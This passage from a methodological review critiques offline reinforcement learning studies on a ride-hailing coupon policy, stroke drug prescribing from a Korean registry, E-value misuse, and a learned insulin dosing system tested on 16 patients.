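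The real data cover ride requests in one city from 16 to 22 September. The coupon was for 20% off. The reward is the price paid after the discount, or zero if the customer doesn't order. Shi and colleagues compared two policies. One gives coupons to a random half of customers. The other gives them to 70% of customers in areas with far more idle drivers than requests and to 30% elsewhere.

| Method | Estimated advantage of the targeted policy | 95% confidence interval |
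|---|---|---|
| With the mediator | 0.63 | 0.03 to 1.23 |
| Assuming no hidden confounding | −0.96 | −2.07 to 0.14 |

Shi and colleagues take the first result as support for their method because they expected the targeted policy to be better. The support is weak, because the lower limit is barely above zero and the other method's interval includes small positive values, so the two results are not clearly incompatible. In a simulator that the researchers fitted to the same data, the targeted policy's advantage was 0.17. A randomised comparison of the two policies would have settled the question, and a ride-hailing platform could run one more easily than a hospital.

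### Does the discount carry the whole effect?

The platform result also depends on the three conditions. Two changes to the coupon example show what happens when they fail.

| | True effect of the coupon | Front-door estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| The coupon itself also raises orders by 5 points | +0.21 | +0.16 |
| Other discounts are rarer at busy times | +0.13 | +0.05 |

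In the second row, the coupon reminds people to order whether or not they get a discount, so the formula recovers only the part of the effect that passes through the discount. Shi and colleagues argue that customers see the final price and don't know which promotion produced it, so they can respond only to the price. This argument is reasonable for an unannounced discount, but less so for a programme that the app recommends to the customer by name.

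In the third row, a customer with a coupon gets a discount 95% of the time when it is quiet and 70% when it is busy. Without a coupon, the figures are 30% and 5%. In the log, 90% of customers with coupons and 10% of those without still get discounts, but the estimate is less than half the true effect. This failure seems the more likely one on a real platform, because staff who withhold coupons during a concert to discourage requests have the same reason to withdraw other promotions. Shi and colleagues state that the final discount is independent of the hidden events once the coupon is known, but their description of the platform doesn't rule out such a dependence. Their data do include a measure of the balance between drivers and requests, which may capture some of the difference between busy and quiet times.

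An analyst cannot test the three conditions from the log alone, because any table of coupons, discounts and orders is compatible with all of them. But weather records and event calendars are usually public, so the analyst could check whether customers with the same coupon status got fewer discounts during storms and concerts. If they did, the analyst could add those events to the recorded state.

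Shi and colleagues suggest medicine as another application, with the treatment as the action and the dose as the mediator. They argue that the dose depends on the patient's age, weight and clinical condition. But a doctor who thinks a patient looks frail may lower the dose without recording why, which would give the mediator its own hidden cause.

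## A stroke registry: an apparent gain over physicians that did not survive checking

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors then prescribe drugs to prevent another clot, and for many patients the guidelines leave the choice open. In the preprint *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (August 2026), Rhee used offline reinforcement learning on data from a Korean stroke registry to look for a better prescribing policy. The learned policy seemed to improve on the doctors' choices, but the gain disappeared when Rhee subtracted each patient's predicted outcome from the reward.

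Rhee blames confounding through the reward. The gain's disappearance is a useful warning, but this explanation is doubtful because subtracting a prediction of this kind should not change a correct evaluation.

### Two decisions and a reward

The registry has 129,033 records from 20 hospitals. Rhee kept 44,894 patients who were admitted after national guidelines changed in April 2018 and whose condition three months later was on record. Most of their strokes were mild.

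Each patient's treatment has two steps, the acute phase and discharge. At each step the policy receives 421 features, such as age, laboratory results and stroke severity, and picks one of six options. Physicians gave 59% of patients two antiplatelet drugs, which stop blood cells from clumping. Another 16% got an anticoagulant, which slows clotting, and a statin, which lowers cholesterol, while 15% got antiplatelet treatment with a statin. The other options were an anticoagulant alone (2.5%), a single antiplatelet drug (1.7%) and none of these drugs (5.6%).

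The reward depends mainly on the modified Rankin Scale, a disability score from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). At three months, the standard reward is

−score/6, minus 0.3 if the patient died, plus 0.1 if the score is 0 or 1

The final reward is therefore 0.1 for a patient without symptoms, −0.5 for one with a score of 3, and −1.3 for one who died. Another reward, given after the first step, depends on the change in stroke severity over 24 hours, but it is set to zero for the about 80% of records that lack that measurement.

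### How the gain came and went

Rhee first tried five families of offline algorithms with the same reward, and none showed an improvement over physicians. The later tests used only conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the log. Rhee designed 14 rewards in all and evaluated the learned policies with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE).

With the standard reward, the estimated gain over physicians was +0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got clearly worse within 72 hours raised it to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

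Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's three-month score from 743 recorded features that did not include the treatments. The adjusted reward is −(score − predicted score)/6, which is positive when a patient does better than predicted. When Rhee subtracted predictions from both the three-month score and the penalty, the gain fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291).

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
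|---|---|---|
| Standard, three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Standard with penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Three-month score minus prediction, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Three-month score minus prediction, original penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Predictions subtracted from both score and penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
| One-year score | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
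| One-year score minus prediction | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

All of these gains are small. One point on the disability scale is worth 1/6, or 0.167, so +0.0101 is about 6% of a point. The p-values also overstate the certainty, because they were calculated as if 15 estimates from overlapping sets of patients were independent. In a stricter test with one average for each of three random seeds, the gain of +0.0069 was not significant.

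### Checking the evaluation itself

Importance weighting was not usable here because the effective sample size, a standard check on it, was too small. This is (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, or roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. For the policy learned from the standard reward, it was 94 out of 44,894, or 0.21%, compared with a common minimum of 10%. It was this low mainly because physicians seldom prescribed an anticoagulant alone, while the policy often recommended that treatment for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that promotes clots.

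Rhee therefore relied on FQE as the "least problematic" method. But FQE learns from the same records, so its network has to extrapolate from few cases where physicians rarely took the recommended action. Rhee also tried an estimator that corrects FQE with capped importance weights. With the standard reward, the two estimates of the gain differed by 0.055, eight times the gain itself.

Another shortcut is to evaluate a policy with the same Q-network that produced it. In about 450 training runs, this gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's. The policy picks the actions that its network rates highest, including some that the network overrates, so evaluating the policy with that network counts the errors as gains. FQE avoids this bias by fitting a new network to a fixed policy.

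### What an E-value measures

Rhee also calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the gain, using the E-value, a measure that VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. Their example is a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed ones. The study did not adjust for smoking, which might explain part of the difference. The E-value follows in three steps:

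1. Suppose a hidden factor multiplies the risk of death by at most r₁, and is at most r₂ times as common in one group as in the other. It can then inflate the observed risk ratio by at most r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂ − 1).
2. Set r₁ and r₂ to the same number E. The most the factor can inflate the ratio is now E²/(2E − 1).
3. Set this equal to the observed risk ratio RR and solve for E, which gives E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

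For a risk ratio of 3.9, the E-value is about 7.3. Smoking could explain the whole difference if it were linked to both formula feeding and death by risk ratios of about 7.3 each, but not if both links were weaker. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and were twice as common among mothers who used formula, it could account for a risk ratio of only 4 × 2/5 = 1.6.

The analyst chooses the sensitivity parameter Γ, which limits only the hidden factor's link with the action. The E-value, calculated from the result, covers the factor's links with both the action and the outcome.

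### An E-value of 18.37, or about 1.2

Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101. This looks very reassuring, since VanderWeele and Ding note that even twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common in biomedical research.

But the E-value formula needs a risk ratio, and Rhee had a difference between two policy values. Rhee converted it with

RR = exp(gain / standard error of the gain)

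which depends on how precise the estimate is as well as on how large it is. Rhee treated the 15 evaluation runs as only three independent ones. Treating all 15 as independent would raise the E-value from 18.37 to 302, with no change in the gain. A proper E-value does not behave this way. VanderWeele and Ding stress that a larger sample cannot make it arbitrarily large.

For a continuous outcome, the E-value calculation uses d, the difference divided by the outcome's standard deviation, and approximates the risk ratio as exp(0.91 × d). The disability score has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or 0.28 in reward units. This gives d = 0.0101/0.28 = 0.036, a risk ratio of about 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. The E-value is approximate because the reward has terms besides the score, but it means a very weak hidden confounder could explain the gain.

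Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives values that are too high. Rhee still uses 18.37 to argue that an E-value can be reassuring when a result is confounded, although the standard conversion would not have given a reassuring value.

### Why subtracting a prediction should change nothing

Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding". Sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and have worse outcomes, and the three-month score partly reflects how ill they were at the start. According to Rhee, the evaluation wrongly counts this pattern as a benefit of the learned policy.

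However, the evaluation compares both policies on the same patients. Let b(x₀) be any function of the features recorded before treatment. Subtracting it from the reward lowers both policies' values by the same average amount, E[b(x₀)], apart from a discount factor that is also the same for both:

(V(π) − E[b(x₀)]) − (V(physicians) − E[b(x₀)]) = V(π) − V(physicians)

The drug example from the first section shows this. With severity on record, treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.70, which is 0.05 higher than the 0.65 under the doctors' treatment choices. A prediction model trained on the doctors' records would predict recovery rates of 0.48 for severe patients and 0.82 for mild ones. If everyone got the drug, severe patients would do 0.02 better than predicted and mild ones 0.08 better, an average of 0.05. Under the doctors' choices, the average difference between actual and predicted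 recovery is zero, so the gain is still 0.05.

A reward can therefore depend heavily on initial severity without biasing the comparison, as long as the evaluation adjusts for severity. The registry recorded severity on admission and Rhee's state included it, so severity is not a hidden confounder in the strict sense. The problem is not a flaw in the E-value either, because the E-value concerns only confounders that the analysis has not adjusted for.

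### What could explain the fall

Part of the three-month fall may come from a change in the goal. The standard reward has an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a good recovery, and the adjusted reward drops both. The one-year comparison avoids this problem because one version of the reward subtracts the average score of all patients and the other subtracts each patient's predicted score. The gain still fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004, so the change of goal cannot be the whole explanation.

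Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, so the learned policy changed too. With the three-month prediction subtracted, the effective sample rose from 0.21% to 2.5%. Importance weights depend on a policy's recommendations, not on the reward, so the new policy must have made different recommendations, probably closer to the physicians' choices. If so, its results could differ less from theirs, and its small gain would not show that the first policy's larger gain was false.

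A third possibility is confounding by variables that were in the registry but not in the state. The prediction model used 743 features and the state only 421. One of the missing features was the classification of the stroke's cause, which is related to both the choice of drug and the outcome. Leaving it out could bias FQE just as an unrecorded confounder would.

Subtracting predictions can reduce that kind of bias. If severity were missing from the state in the drug example, FQE would estimate the value of treating everyone at 0.58, which is 0.07 below the doctors' result. After subtracting predictions based on severity, it would estimate a gain of 0.03, much closer to the true gain of 0.05.

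But the subtraction may also have removed real benefits. Rhee describes the 743 features as available at admission, but the variables removed only when building the state include disability and severity scores at discharge, so the prediction model may have used them. If it did, it could have absorbed some of the effect of earlier treatment. Rhee estimates that the model absorbed at most 27% of a treatment's effect, but this calculation assumes that all the features were measured before treatment.

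Finally, FQE may have adjusted poorly for the severity information it had. Rhee's check with a simpler method suggests this. The method estimates a statin's benefit as the difference between two models' predictions, one for outcomes with a statin and one for outcomes without. Subtracting the predicted scores cut this benefit by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088. A correct estimate should have stayed the same, because no policy changed in this comparison and the models used nearly the same features as the prediction model.

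However, the figures from this check may not be reliable. A difference of 0.0355 in reward units equals 0.21 points on the disability scale, but an appendix gives the benefit as only 0.006 points for what appears to be the same unadjusted comparison.

The rows with the early-worsening penalty also suggest that the procedure is unstable. Subtracting the prediction from the three-month score alone lowered the estimate from +0.0101 to −0.0065, significantly worse than physicians. Subtracting a prediction from the penalty as well raised it to +0.0025. Rhee interprets the first change as confounding that accounts for 218.6% of the overall fall. But the second change, which only subtracted a function of the recorded features, still moved the estimate by 0.0090, more than the gain under the standard reward.

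Evaluating one fixed policy with both rewards would help to separate these explanations. If its gain changed, the evaluation would be at fault, and if not, the difference between the policies would explain the fall. Rhee evaluated each policy only with the reward it was learned from, so the results don't show which explanation is right. Still, the original gain was too sensitive to the choice of reward to count as evidence of better treatment.

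### Other limits of the study

Rhee is the only author and works for JLK Inc., a medical AI company. The results come from one registry, and other researchers need permission to use its patient data. The hospitals already followed guidelines closely, so a policy had little room to improve on their care. The analysis also left out about 4,900 patients who had no three-month score and whose strokes were more severe on average.

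The study reveals little about sequences of decisions, because 414 of the 421 features were almost identical at both steps. Six of the other seven only record the treatment, and the seventh is the 24-hour severity score, which is missing for most patients. The policy recommended the same option at both steps for 73% of patients.

Disability after three months is also a weak measure of drugs meant mainly to prevent later strokes. Rhee therefore compared treatments directly on how often patients had another stroke caused by a clot, and found no significant reduction for any of them.

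### Checklists for clinical reinforcement learning

Rhee proposes six checks for studies of this kind:

1. Evaluate the policy with FQE, and do not rely on direct Q-values alone if they are at least twice as large.
2. Check that the effective sample is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate an E-value for hidden confounding.
4. Subtract predicted prognosis from the reward and see whether the gain survives.
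5. Compare the result with methods that do not use reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether the result is stable across subgroups.

These checks come from the same study, which fails the one on effective sample size, and nobody has yet validated them on other data. Rhee applied them to three widely cited papers, including the AI Clinician study, and found that none reported FQE. But FQE can also be badly wrong when the state omits a confounder, so reporting it would not have shown whether their gains were real. The prognosis check is useful if analysts keep the policy fixed, because any change would then mean there was a problem with the evaluation.

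In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) ask three broader questions: whether the algorithm had access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions, how large the effective sample was, and whether the policy will behave as intended with new patients. The first is the most relevant to the registry study, because the state left out recorded features that may have influenced treatment.

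In one sepsis study, 3,855 patients gave an effective sample of only a few dozen (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, 2018). The effective sample is larger when a policy stays close to what doctors already do, so Gottesman and colleagues expect learning from records to be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

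In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard procedure for learning and evaluating such policies. They argue that without one, earlier studies often used methods that risked overfitting policies and evaluating them inaccurately.

### Testing a learned policy on patients

A trial avoids the main problem with these evaluations, because the researchers can observe what happens when doctors follow the policy. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which presents a policy for herbal prescriptions learned from past records, calls its result hypothesis-generating until a trial tests it. Patients whose treatment matched the policy were more likely to stay in remission, but the paper acknowledges that they may simply have had better care in general.

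Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, did try a learned policy on patients. They trained a system to recommend insulin doses using the records of 12,981 hospital patients. One part predicts how a patient's blood glucose will respond, and the second part learns doses by trial and error on those predictions. The second part also learns to imitate doctors, which keeps its recommendations close to doses in the records.

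Before the trial, an expert panel chose insulin doses for 40 patients. The system's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. This measures agreement with experts rather than benefit to patients.

The trial then used the system to treat 16 patients. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But the trial had no comparison group. Glucose often falls in hospital as doctors adjust insulin, so it might have fallen as much without the system. Wang and colleagues call the results preliminary and recommend larger studies with more varied patients.
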